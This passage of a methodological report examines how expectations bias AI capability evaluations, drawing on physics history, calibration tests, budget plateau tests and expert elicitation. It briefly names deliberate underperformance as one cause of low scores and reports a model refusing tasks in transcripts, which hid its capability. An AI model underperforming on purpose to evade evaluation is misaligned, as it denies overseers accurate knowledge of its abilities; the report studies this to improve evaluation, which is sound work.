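If $f$ is 30% and $q$ is 80%, the probability that the set-up is faulty after a match is about 10%, so a match is reassuring. If $q$ is 50%, the probability stays at 30%, and a match provides no evidence about the set-up. If $q$ is 30%, the probability rises to 50%, and a match should worry the evaluators.

*Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* takes the stricter view that agreement with earlier measurements contains no real information about whether a measurement is internally correct. In this example, that is true only when $q$ is 50%. But evaluators rarely know $q$, and it is probably lowest when a new model breaks the trend. The example exaggerates in one respect, since a real fault will seldom lower the score by exactly as many points as the model has gained. Usually a fault will cancel only part of the gain and leave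 a score somewhat above the forecast, which a busy team may still accept as "broadly" right.

Small early runs can't detect much more than a complete breakdown. The Network suggests 2 to 5 tasks for the first exploration and for the comparison with published scores. A model that should solve 80% of tasks would fail all five tasks about once in 3,000 runs, so five failures are a clear warning. But a model with a true success rate of 60% solves two or fewer out of five about 32% of the time, and an evaluator who expected 40% would see nothing unusual in that result.

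The developer's and evaluator's figures may also share a fault. If both teams set the token cap too low for the model, their scores will agree and both will be too low. An outside team that scores below the developer has a reason to look for faults in its own set-up, which helps to prevent an underestimate, but a team that scores above the developer may start to doubt a real success.

The Network also recommends reading transcripts, especially those of failed runs, and using software to scan the rest, so it is not telling evaluators to ignore unsurprising results. Its guidance mainly covers automated tests with existing benchmarks and leaves the problems specific to agent tests, such as long hacking tasks, to other documents. It acknowledges that evaluators may lack the resources for every check but does not say which to do first. Comparing a result with a known score is one of the quickest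 checks, so a team that is short of time may well do that and skip the transcripts.

### A serious fault behind an ordinary pass rate

A review by the UK AI Security Institute shows what such a team could miss. The institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which had each attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times per puzzle. The pass rates looked reasonable, as newer models solved more puzzles and the newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of them at least once.

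The transcripts contained problems that these figures did not show. One older model didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It kept refusing, usually by typing its refusal into the tool meant for submitting answers, and it used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve those puzzles. Of the two newest models, one had a warning about the developer's usage policy in about 31% of its transcripts, and the other hardly used its reasoning mode, although the staff had set it to high.

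The scoring method helps to hide such faults, because a puzzle counted as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If a model would solve a puzzle in 10% of attempts but refuses a random 30% of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls only from 65% to 52%. For a puzzle it would otherwise solve half the time, the chance stays above 98%.

The UK AI Security Institute found these problems by reading a sample of transcripts from every model, including those with unremarkable scores. It doesn't report what its staff had expected, so the review is not evidence that a forecast influenced anyone. The review also doesn't show how many more puzzles the models would have solved without the faults. A score can fall short of a model's ability for many reasons, including refusals, a degraded copy of the model, limited compute and deliberate underperformance, and any of them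 can by chance produce the score evaluators expected.

### Choosing which settings to report

Suppose a team tries five reasonable combinations of prompt and scaffold, and the model scores 38, 46, 51, 57 and 61%. If the team expected 40%, it may report 38% and call those settings the most typical, whereas if it expected 60%, it may report 61% and call those settings the best elicitation. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who sees only one score can't tell that the five scores spanned 23 points.

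Physicists make similar choices when they decide which recorded events to keep. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* explains that many cut-off values can be equally good in principle, but the result changes depending on which one is chosen, usually by no more than its statistical uncertainty. An experimenter can therefore move a result closer to the accepted value through choices that each look reasonable.

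When Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge, he claimed in print to have included every oil drop from 60 consecutive days, but his notebooks show that he left some out. He excluded some because the equipment had failed and, according to Jeng, a few others because the charge was too far from the value he believed in. AI evaluators face similar decisions when a run crashes or a model cheats, and their reasons for excluding a run can also range from sound to dishonest.

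METR's treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good counterexample. It published all three of its estimates, although it could have reported only the lowest, which was closest to the trend. The Network recommends recording which settings evaluators tried, which they discarded and why, so that outsiders can judge whether the final choice was fair.

### Measurements that stay close to earlier ones

Many past measurements in physics can be compared with later, better ones. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined the history of the fundamental constants and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. This alone doesn't show that expectations influenced the measurements, since an unnoticed flaw in the equipment would have the same effect.

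The pattern of the results is more suspicious. In Henrion and Fischhoff's graph of the speed of light, which Jeng reproduces, the measurements cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. This happened twice. Henrion and Fischhoff also looked at a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which should equal exactly one if all calibrations are correct. Given the stated errors, the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of being so close to one.

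Measurements pulled toward an accepted value can be both too close together and too far from the truth. Suppose the accepted value is 40, the true value is 60, and unbiased measurements would scatter around 60 with a typical error of 5. If all the experimenters unconsciously move their results halfway to the accepted value, the reports will scatter around 50 with a typical spread of 2.5. If they still state an error of 5, their results will agree more closely than that error implies, but the average will be two error bars from the truth.

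In 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property that their theory predicted would be 1. They found 1.02, with an error of 0.10, although the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after he heard of their result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. This change is hard to explain unless the published number influenced his work, though Jeng notes that nobody can say exactly where it did.

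The closest thing to an experiment on this question comes from a group that believed it had found free quarks. Its measured charges were close to plus or minus one third of the electron's, as the theory predicted. The group then added a secret offset to its original data, so that it wouldn't know the answer while it repeated the calculations. With the offset removed, the charges were 0.19 and 0.25, which fitted no major theory. The data were the same both times, so choices made in the calculations must have greatly affected the result.

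Physicists disagree about how common such influence is. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) attributes the changes in published values of the speed of light largely to peer pressure. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) is more sceptical. It discusses four other quantities whose measurements agreed better with the averages of the time than with today's values, but notes that the large jumps coincided with large gains in accuracy. It takes this as a sign of a new technique and sees no evident bias. A new technique does explain the jumps, but it explains the earlier close agreement on a wrong value only if the older experiments shared an error.

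### One distance and two explanations

Astronomers have debated both explanations in the case of published distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy. Before 2001, these distances ranged from about 136,000 to 188,000 light-years. A major project with the Hubble Space Telescope then adopted a value of about 163,000 light-years, give or take 5%, and the disagreement among published distances almost vanished.

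*A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (Schaefer, 2007) collected 31 measurements from the years after the Hubble value. About 68% were within half an error bar of that value, although only 38% should have been. Schaefer suggested several ways in which the Hubble value could have biased later measurements toward it. Astronomers can choose among reasonable inputs, and they delay or abandon papers with odd results while they look for flaws. Referees also examine such papers more strictly.

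He also looked at the Small Magellanic Cloud, which poses much the same measuring problem but had no published consensus distance from the Hubble project. The typical deviation from the standard value fell from 1.24 error bars to 0.43 for the Large Magellanic Cloud, but did not fall for the smaller galaxy. This fits the idea that the consensus value caused the clustering, though the later figure for the smaller galaxy rests on only five measurements.

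de Grijs, Wicker and Bono (2014), in *Clustering of Local Group distances*, compiled 233 distances and reached a different conclusion. They found that successive papers had often used overlapping samples of stars, the same methods and the same calibrations, so the results naturally agreed. They considered strong publication bias unlikely to be the main cause. Schaefer had judged 29 of his 31 papers completely independent, so the dispute is largely about how much the papers had in common.

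However, the two sides agree about the range. Schaefer warned that astronomers should treat the distance as uncertain by about 5%, not the 1% that the tight cluster suggested. De Grijs and colleagues recommended almost the same distance, with nearly the same 5% uncertainty. The consensus value had probably been right, but whatever caused the clustering, the later papers added less information than their number implied.

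Cosmology shows a similar pattern. In *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, Croft and Dailey (2011) compared 637 published values with results from WMAP, a satellite that mapped the afterglow of the Big Bang. Before 2000, the stated errors were about half as large as they should have been. But of 28 measurements of the density of dark energy since 2003, only 2 were more than one error bar from the WMAP value, when about 9 should have been. Independent measurements with correct error bars would agree that well about once in 500 times. Croft and Dailey suspect confirmation bias, but shared data or overly large error bars could produce the same agreement.

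### How far the comparison with physics holds

Like these physicists, AI evaluators have many adjustable settings and a well-known earlier number. They also share benchmarks, scaffolds and software, so two teams' results can agree because both have the same fault, as the astronomers' results may have.

A physical constant stays the same, but evaluators expect each new model to be better than the last, so a higher score is not automatically a reason to suspect a mistake. They are more likely to expect scores to follow a trend, and they would be slow to notice a model that departs from it. A correction to a physics measurement can move the result either way, whereas better elicitation mostly raises a model's score, so stopping early tends to produce underestimates.

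Computers remove some opportunities for bias. In 1978, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 studies in which people had recorded about 140,000 observations by hand, and about two-thirds of their recording errors favoured the hypothesis they believed in. Automatic logs largely prevent such errors, except where people grade the answers. However, physicists eventually found their mistakes about the speed of light because they kept measuring it for generations. Developers replace their models within months, so a wrong score for an old model may never be noticed.

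The historical cases can't give an error rate for AI evaluation either, because historians choose striking ones. Direct evidence about AI evaluators is much thinner and consists mainly of their own reports. METR compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with two trend lines and used the long-term trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol, so expectations clearly enter its conclusions, but they did not stop METR from publishing measurements for GPT-5.6 Sol that were far above the trend. In METR's reports and the UK AI Security Institute's review of transcripts, nobody varied what evaluators expected while keeping the model and the tests the same. This evidence therefore can't show how often an expected score changes the work, and the 30% of wrong reports in the worked example could be far too high or too low for a real evaluation team.

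## How can one tell that a range is too narrow?

Evaluators need to compare a range with something that the people who set it didn't control, such as a later outcome, a result obtained with a larger computing budget, or another team's result, because width alone doesn't show that a range is too narrow. They can run several of these tests on finished work, but they need an experiment to show that an expected score made the range too narrow.

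### Counting hits and misses

A coverage test needs a stored list of intervals with their stated probabilities, and an outcome for each one. If $n$ independent 90% intervals are sound, the probability that $h$ or fewer of them contain the outcome is

$$P(H \le h) = \sum_{j=0}^{h} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.9^{\,j}\, 0.1^{\,n-j}$$

If each 90% range independently has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the probability of 13 or fewer hits out of 20 is about 0.2%, so chance is a poor explanation for that result. The probability of 3 or fewer hits out of 5 is about 8%, so that result is only weak evidence that the ranges are too narrow, even though the hit rate is lower.

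Passing the test can also be weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough. With 20 intervals, a tester might flag the set as too narrow at 15 hits or fewer, a result that sound intervals would produce about 4% of the time. This rule would almost always flag intervals with a true coverage of 50%. It would flag intervals with a true coverage of 70% about three times in four, and those with 80% only 37% of the time.

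The direction of the misses also matters. If all seven missed outcomes are above their intervals, the intervals are probably too low, because if they were well centred, all seven misses would fall on the same side less than 2% of the time. Misses on both sides suggest that the intervals are too narrow. The tester should also record the widths, since anyone can reach 90% coverage with 18 ranges of 0–100% and two extremely narrow ones.

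Forecasts of related models aren't independent. Suppose the 20 intervals cover four models from each of five release seasons. If the forecasters overlooked a new training method in one season, all four of that season's models may beat their forecasts for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.5 within each season, the formula used earlier for related tasks gives the 20 intervals the weight of about eight independent ones. Thirteen hits out of 20 are then roughly equivalent to 5 out of 8, which has a probability of 4%, not 0.2%. One can simply choose one interval per season in advance and count only those, although this throws data away.

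A harder problem is that nobody observes a model's true capability. Evaluators can instead give an interval for something observable, such as the model's score on a hidden set of tasks using 50 million tokens. They can also check the interval against a later, better measurement of the same model, but must then allow for that measurement's error. If both measurements have errors of the same size, a sound 90% interval from the first will contain the second score only about 76% of the time, so a tester who expected 90% would wrongly conclude that sound intervals are too narrow.

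When ranges come from expert judgement, organisers can add questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Roger Cooke's method of structured expert judgement uses such questions in fields like volcanology, nuclear safety and public health. In 33 professional studies since 2006, a statistical test rejected the calibration of 227 of 320 experts at the 5% level. It would have rejected about 16 if all of them had been well calibrated. The questions have to come from the experts' field, because an early study found that experts' results on general knowledge did not predict their results in their own subject.

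### Raising the budget

The plateau test asks whether a score still rises when the model gets a larger computing budget and everything else stays the same. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining slope at the budget cap $B$ as

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

where $y$ is the score in percentage points. A model that scores 52% at 5 million tokens and 55% at 10 million has a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase, far above their limit of 1 for a flat curve. Its score is a lower bound, and an interval that covers only chance and the choice of tasks may lie entirely below what the model can do with more tokens.

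The cheapest way to check is to reuse finished runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, applied the same method to two benchmarks. Success rose with the budget on Cybench's hacking puzzles, but not reliably on a defensive benchmark, where agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed a key field. Transcripts can thus show why a curve is flat, but old runs can't show what would happen above the largest budget tried.

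Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, use a statistical test to locate the plateau. They start fresh runs at each budget and make the agent keep working until it has used up the budget. They calculate how much each task's result changes from one budget to the next, and put a lower confidence bound on the average gain. The plateau is the budget reached by the last step whose bound is above zero. With the model Qwen3-235B on 189 search tasks, each step from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens of accumulated text brought a significant gain. For the step to 128,000, the bound was −4.5 points, so they put the plateau at 112,000.

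For a safety evaluation, this rule puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Suppose that doubling the budget lets a model solve five more of 71 hacking puzzles but lose two others. The average gain is 4.2 percentage points, with bounds of about −2 and +10. The rule finds no significant gain, although the true gain could be 10 points. Evaluators who want to claim a plateau should show that the upper bound is small. If the true gain were zero and results changed as often as in this example, they would need around 670 tasks with one run each, or fewer tasks with more runs, to get the upper bound below 2 points.

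A plateau also applies only to the model and method tested. In the cyber part of UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office doubled the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million for two open models and got almost no additional successes. One model tended to give up early, and the other used its extra tokens unproductively. UK AISI warns that more capable models may behave differently, and suggests choosing the limit beforehand by testing a comparable model. That is a sensible start, but newer models have made much better use of tokens than their predecessors, so the test needs repeating on the new model itself.

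Evaluators should also increase the number of attempts. In Li and colleagues' study, making runs longer often stopped helping, but going from one independent run to four raised the share of tasks with at least one success by roughly half. The agents often could not tell which of their answers was right, though an attacker usually can.

### Giving the model to a second team

A team's range can't include the effect of choices the team never varied, but a second team has to make those choices for itself. The second team should get the same version of the model and the same question, but not the first team's result. Both teams should write down a score and a range before they compare.

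In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the UK and Singapore all tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two ordinary benchmarks, neither of them about dangerous capabilities:

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 94.8 ± 0.6% | 96.4 ± 0.5% |
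| SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3 ± 0.4% | 82.7 ± 0.3% |

On the reading test, the American and British scores differ by 9.4 points. Even if the stated errors are standard errors, chance would typically produce a difference of only about half a point. The teams varied their prompts on purpose, and the American team spent extra time tuning its own. Each interval may have been right for one prompt, but all were much too narrow to support a general claim about how well the model reads.

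The differences in mathematics came from limits on answer length and from how the software extracted answers. The teams found this by sharing code and reading transcripts together. They also met every week, so their close final scores are not independent confirmation. A second team working blind would have provided that, at least until the two teams shared their results.

When two teams use the same tasks, their results can differ by more than chance even if their intervals overlap. In the earlier example of 20 tasks with five runs each, the 95% interval was ±15 points, but most of that came from the choice of tasks, which affects both teams equally. If the two scores differed only because of chance variation between runs, they should be within about 11 points of each other 95% of the time. A gap of 14 points would therefore suggest that the set-ups differ, even though each score lies inside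 the other team's interval.

A second team with worse access may get a lower score for that reason alone. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators often can't examine a model's internal workings and have only days to test it. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers should share their internal results, which help outsiders find blind spots. Sharing them before the outside team has scored the model would break the blinding, so the team could submit its score and range first, then receive the developer's results and investigate the differences, with both versions on record.

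### Planting faults

*Blind Analysis as a Correction for Confirmatory Bias* (2017) uses the term "disconfirmation bias" for selective checking, in which people examine surprising results more closely than expected ones. People with this bias should find the same fault more often when it produces a surprise. An organiser can measure the bias by planting a fault and randomly deciding whether it leads to the expected result or a surprising one.

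Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, did this with applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants first saw six real trials of a teaching method, with positive effects of 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, and then guessed the effect in a new, invented trial. More than 87% guessed a value in that range. They then analysed data in which 99 stood for a missing test score, as explained in the documentation. Half of the applicants received data in which treating the 99s as real scores gave an effect of about +0.15, as expected. For the other half, the same mistake gave an effect of about −0.16. With the missing scores removed, the effect was close to zero in both groups.

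Of the 1,036 people who took the test, 807 had shown they could run the required analysis. Those 807 were almost 20% more likely to detect the error when the error produced the unexpected result. To keep the hiring fair, a second question reversed the results for the two groups, and everyone could correct earlier answers before submitting.

This is close to an evaluator's situation, because people saw earlier results, formed an expectation and then analysed new data. But the unexpected result was also negative, and a finding that a teaching programme harms pupils may look suspicious whatever people had expected. The applicants also knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful than usual.

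Journal reviewers show a larger gap. In a trial with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, those who read a manuscript with a positive finding detected an average of 0.41 planted errors, while those who read an otherwise identical manuscript that found no difference detected 0.85. A positive finding isn't quite the same as an expected one, but nothing else in the manuscripts gave reviewers a reason to check one version less carefully.

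In an AI evaluation, organisers could plant a broken tool, a low token limit or a script that misreads correct answers. Such faults are realistic, since agents in the joint exercise ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The organisers would adjust the remaining runs so that the same fault gives some evaluators the score they expect and others a surprising one. Neither version could be used for real safety decisions, and each fault would have to be equally visible in both. SaferAI's reviewer caught all three altered baselines, but he faced only half of this test, because nobody varied whether the altered numbers matched his expectations.

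### Running every defensible analysis

A team can also test its range without new people. Before it sees the results, it lists the choices it could defend, such as three prompts, two scaffolds, three scoring rules and two ways to treat crashed runs, which combine into 36 analyses. If the reported interval is 40–50% and the 36 results run from 31 to 63%, the interval leaves out much of the variation that defensible choices produce. The team can apply new scoring rules to existing transcripts, but new prompts and scaffolds require new runs.

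The choice of scoring method alone can change many verdicts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four scoring methods to the same 2,160 attempts at tau2-bench, a test of conversational agents that use tools. The benchmark's own scoring and a judge model (a language model that grades the attempts) gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of them. When the judge graded the same attempt twice, its verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. A team that estimated scoring error by running the judge twice would therefore find almost no error.

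The two methods disagreed on about 946 attempts. Their pass rates could be equal if the disagreements cancelled out, or up to 44 points apart if they all went the same way. In the joint exercise, where human graders checked two judge models' grading of agents' safety, the models disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases. For most languages the models were more lenient than the humans, so their errors would not cancel out.

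The mix of tasks belongs on the list too. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew 100 test sets of 1,000 questions under each of four sampling strategies, and found that both scores and rankings changed systematically with the mix.

The 36 combinations are not a random sample, so their spread is not a statistical interval. If nine of them put a model above a danger threshold, it doesn't follow that the model has a 25% chance of being above it. Critics could widen the spread by adding choices that nobody would defend, and a team could narrow it by leaving out inconvenient ones.

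Taking the highest result also creates a bias. As *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out, the maximum over several prompts exceeds their average even for a model that only guesses. On 100 questions with four options each, such a model averages 25%, but the best of five independent scores would average about 30%. Evaluators who want the best setting, as they often should when assessing misuse, can avoid this bias by rerunning that setting on fresh tasks.

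The full set of analyses can also reveal selective reporting. If teams chose which of the 36 results to publish without regard to the forecast, the published result would be the one closest to the forecast in about one of every 36 evaluations. If a team's published result is repeatedly the closest, the team should explain why. The reason may be innocent, because forecasts come from earlier models tested with standard settings, and the same settings may produce a similar score again.

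### Randomising the expected score

None of these tests shows whether an expected score narrowed a range. To find out, organisers would have to randomly assign evaluators different expected scores for the same model.

The organisers also need a known answer. They could take an existing model and a pool of 300 tasks, run the model many times on all of them with careful elicitation and a large budget, and use the average as the reference score. Each evaluator would get 20 random tasks and estimate the reference score, giving a best guess and a 90% interval. The organisers could release recorded runs whenever an evaluator asked for more, so they would pay for the computing only once. They would plant faults in a few of the recordings.

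A third of the evaluators would see a forecast 10 points below the reference score, a third would see one 10 points above it, and a third would see none. To avoid deceiving anyone, the organisers could use genuine forecasts and say that such forecasts typically miss by about 10 points. The group without a forecast should record its range before anyone asks what it had expected, because writing down a guess can widen a range, as Block and Harper found.

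Suppose 20 tasks alone justify an interval of about ±16 points. The forecast is then about as reliable as the test, and an ideal evaluator would give the two equal weight. If errors follow bell curves, the possible patterns look like this:

| Effect of the forecast | Gap between the centres of the low and high groups | Width compared with no forecast | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Same | 90% |
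| Shift only | 10 points | Same | 99% |
| Justified narrowing | 10 points | 29% narrower | 91% |
| Harmful narrowing | 10 points | 50% narrower | 74% |
| Harmful narrowing without a shift | None | 50% narrower | 59% |

Ideal evaluators would also show a gap between the low and high groups, so a gap is not an error in itself. Coverage distinguishes justified narrowing from harmful narrowing. It also depends on the quality of the forecasts. If the forecasts missed by 30 points and evaluators still moved halfway towards them, coverage would fall to about 61% even if their ranges stayed the same width. If coverage were equally low in all three groups, the evaluators would be overconfident for some other reason.

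Records of budgets and faults would help explain a gap between the groups. If the low group stopped sooner, and the gap disappeared when the organisers recalculated all scores at the same budget, early stopping would be the likely cause. Selective checking would instead lead the low group to miss more of the faults that lower the score, and the high group to miss more of those that raise it.

The table shows how many independent estimates each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting each difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. These numbers are based on best guesses with a standard deviation of 15 points and range widths that typically vary by a factor of 1.8 either way.

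| What the organisers compare | Difference | Estimates per group |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 10 points | 36 |
| Width | 29% narrower | 47 |
| Coverage | 90% against 74% | 87 |
| Coverage | 90% against 80% | 197 |
| Share of planted faults found | 50% against 60% | 385 |

Each evaluator could assess several models, but one person's estimates are correlated, so each adds less information than an independent estimate. With four models each and a correlation of 0.3 between the results, matching 197 independent estimates per group would take about 94 evaluators per group, or 280 in all. The comparison of faults would take about 550. The field may not have that many professionals to spare. Students or job applicants could take part instead, as they did for Ferman and Finamor, but the results would describe people with less experience and probably weaker expectations. A study with 36 professionals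 per group, each assessing one model, would have a good chance of detecting a 10-point gap in their estimates, but only about a 22% chance of detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 80%.

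## Which methods correct a range that is too narrow?

A good remedy widens the range where the evaluator is likely to be wrong, or removes the error that left the true value outside it. Stretching the range to 0–100% would always include the true value, but nobody could use the result. When the range comes from expert judgement, organisers can change how they ask the questions or correct the answers afterwards. When it comes from test runs, evaluators have to change how they plan, analyse and stop the test.

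### Asking for the bounds first

If people stay too close to their best guess, as Tversky and Kahneman thought, organisers could ask for the bounds before the best guess. In the four-step question, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and then the probability that the true value lies between the two bounds. Advocates of this order expect experts to think of different evidence for each bound. The last step lets experts choose their own probability instead of aiming at 90%, a target that made little difference to the ranges in Block and Harper's experiments.

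Experts will state different probabilities, so the organiser has to convert their ranges to a common level. The usual rule stretches each side in proportion:

$$L_S = B - (B - L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U_S = B + (U - B)\frac{S}{C}$$

The usual rule widens a range by multiplying the distance from the expert's best estimate $B$ to each bound, $L$ and $U$, by $S/C$, where $C$ is the expert's stated probability and $S$ is the level the organiser wants. For example, if an expert gives a range of 30–55% with a best estimate of 40% and a confidence of 70%, the rule multiplies each distance by 1.29 and produces a 90% range of about 27–59%. If errors follow a bell curve, the correct factor is 1.59, which gives 24–64%, so the rule leaves the range too narrow when it raises the probability this far.

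Three online experiments published in 2020 tested whether the order of the questions affects the ranges people give. American and Canadian adults answered 18 questions whose answers were percentages, some about general knowledge and some about what other participants had done or known. Half gave their best estimate first and half gave it last. The order made no significant difference to the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or how often they contained the truth. Converted to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three experiments.

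These results support neither Tversky and Kahneman's prediction that an early guess narrows the range nor Block and Harper's finding that writing one down helps. Best estimates were slightly more accurate when participants gave the bounds first, by about 0.3 standard deviations across the three experiments, but only one of the nine separate comparisons was significant. The participants were not experts and earned the same regardless of accuracy. The researchers also had to exclude many of them, and the main analysis of the third experiment used 154 of the 545 people who finished the survey.

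Asking for bounds first adds almost no work if the organiser wants all four numbers anyway, but it does not reliably correct a narrow range. The evidence for the last step, the confidence judgement, is somewhat better. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues reported in 2010 that experts did better with the four-step question than with a version that left out this step. Budescu and Du found in 2007 that people's 90% ranges were too narrow while their 70% ranges were about right, so an organiser could also ask for a 70% range and calculate the 90% range from it.

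### Ruling values out instead of in

*More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh and Begg, 2018) describes a computer program that builds a range from an expert's comparisons instead of asking for bounds. The program starts with a range wide enough to contain any reasonable answer and shows the expert two random values from it. The expert picks the one they think is closer to the truth and states a confidence between 50% and 100%. If the expert is 100% confident, the program removes every value closer to the rejected number. For example, an expert who is certain that a model's score is closer to 60% than to 20% rules out everything below 40%. After ten pairs, the remaining values form the range.

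The program also calculates a best guess by averaging one value from each pair the expert was unsure about. For example, if the expert is 70% confident that the true value is closer to 60% than to 20%, the program uses 48%, which is 70% of the way from 20% to 60%. Welsh and Begg expected the random pairs to prevent any single number from becoming an anchor, and expected people to keep values they would not have volunteered.

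They compared the program with direct questions in four experiments. People gave minimum and maximum values, so every range should have contained the truth.

| Task | People in the analysis | Coverage with direct questions | Coverage with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of circles on a screen | 31 | 22–27% | 85% |
| The same, with ten direct estimates per picture | 36 | 69% or 89% | 91% |
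| General knowledge | 60 | 37–39% | 72% |
| Prices, share values and weather 7 and 28 days ahead | 158 | About 75% | About 93% |

The gain in the first experiment is less impressive than it looks, because the program's ranges were 264 circles wide on average, while the direct ones were 72–84 wide. The true number always lay between 100 and 300, so a fixed range of 68–332, which is also 264 wide, would have contained it every time without any help from the participants. But the program's best guesses did reflect some of the participants' knowledge, since they had a correlation of 0.64 with the true numbers, while those from the direct questions had almost none.

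The program had another advantage in the general knowledge experiment. For ten of the 15 questions, its starting range ran from zero to two or five times the true answer, which nobody can set without knowing the answer. The other five questions had percentages as answers, so everybody had the same natural limits. On those, people who used the program were overconfident by 20 points relative to their stated confidence, compared with 18 and 25 points for the two direct methods. This comparison is the least favourable to the program, and it is probably the most relevant to AI evaluators because most evaluation scores are also percentages.

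The forecasting trial is the most realistic of the four, because its participants worked in the oil industry and some of the questions concerned oil and gas prices. Welsh and Begg (2015) had reported its main result earlier, in *Reducing overconfidence in forecasting with repeated judgement elicitation*, finding that overconfidence fell from about 25% to 7%. The starting range again caused a problem. For the seven-day silver forecast, the researchers allowed the American staff only 5% either side of the current price. The price moved further than that, so some participants could not have captured it whatever they answered, and the researchers dropped the question. They also could not compare the widths of the ranges directly, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from width alone.

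An organiser can get much of the benefit without the program. In one method from the second experiment, people estimated the same picture ten times, with 30 other pictures mixed in. The researchers took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, and this range contained the truth 89% of the time, almost as often as the program's. The method took 17 minutes instead of three, but only because of the 30 extra pictures. When people estimated the picture ten times in a row, the range contained the truth only 69% of the time, probably because they remembered their earlier answers.

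Clausen and Welsh (2018), in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, tested whether the program removes anchoring. They asked 62 people to forecast football teams' scores after comparing each score with an anchor between 20 and 300 points. The forecasts correlated with the anchors at 0.27 when people were asked directly and at 0.02 when they used the program.

But the program did not make the estimates more accurate. The average error was 46 points with it and 40 without it. This may be because the program drew its pairs from 0–300, so someone who had no idea and answered "50%" every time would get a best guess near 150, well above what most teams score. The program may have replaced a bias towards the anchor with a bias towards the middle of the scale. People who followed football closely anchored less on the direct questions, so the program may be less useful to real experts.

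### Filling bins and weighting experts

Organisers can also divide the whole scale into bins and have the expert spread 100% of probability over them. Suppose an expert does this for a model's score:

| Score | 10–20% | 20–30% | 30–40% | 40–50% | 50–60% | 60–70% | 70–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 35% | 25% | 12% | 5% | 3% |

Cutting off 5% of the probability at each end gives a 90% range of 20–66%. If the same expert had answered 30–50% when asked directly for a 90% range, comparing that answer with the bins would reveal the inconsistency, because the bins from 30% to 50% hold only 60% of the probability.

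Haran, Moore and Morewedge reported promising results in 2010 from asking people to divide probability among bins. This method may also weaken anchors, as drawing a histogram did in Holm and colleagues' hotel experiment. The bins can influence the answer, though, because people may put some probability in every bin they see. Equal bins across the entire scale at least don't favour the score the organiser expects.

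Another approach keeps the same questions but gives more weight to experts with better records. In Roger Cooke's method, each expert's weight depends on how well their ranges fit the questions with known answers and how informative the ranges are, so an expert can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only 9 of 20 answers would get a weight near zero, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in a million times.

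Keeping only the experts who pass a calibration test can leave very few people, since most of the experts in the professional studies failed. Short tests also misclassify some experts. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time will still get nine or ten hits about 15% of the time, while a perfectly calibrated expert will get seven or fewer about 7% of the time. And if everyone on a panel is overconfident, weighting favors the least overconfident expert but doesn't correct that expert's range, which is still too narrow.

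### Widening by a number

With a long enough record, a team can correct its ranges by arithmetic. Suppose its 90% intervals have contained the outcome only 60% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve and the intervals are well centred, an interval with 60% coverage extends 0.842 standard deviations either side of its middle. A 90% interval has to extend 1.645. The team should therefore multiply its widths by

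$$f = \frac{1.645}{0.842} \approx 1.95$$

A range of 30–40% becomes roughly 25–45%. The factor grows quickly as coverage gets worse:

| Actual coverage of "90%" intervals | Multiply the width by |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 |
| 70% | 1.59 |
| 60% | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2.44 |
| 40% | 3.14 |

Short records make the factor very uncertain. If 12 of 20 intervals contained the outcome, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and the factor from 1.3 to 3.5. If 60 of 100 did, the factor could still be between 1.6 and 2.5.

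The team can widen its intervals without assuming that its errors follow a bell curve, which matters if a few of them are very large. For each past interval, it divides the distance between the outcome and the interval's middle by half the interval's width. A ratio of 1 means the outcome fell exactly on a bound. With 20 past intervals, the team multiplies the next interval's width by the 19th smallest ratio. If that ratio is 3, it triples the width. The next case's ratio is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so the widened interval has a 19 in 21 chance, or about 90%, of containing the outcome. This works with as few as nine past cases, but only if the new case resembles them.

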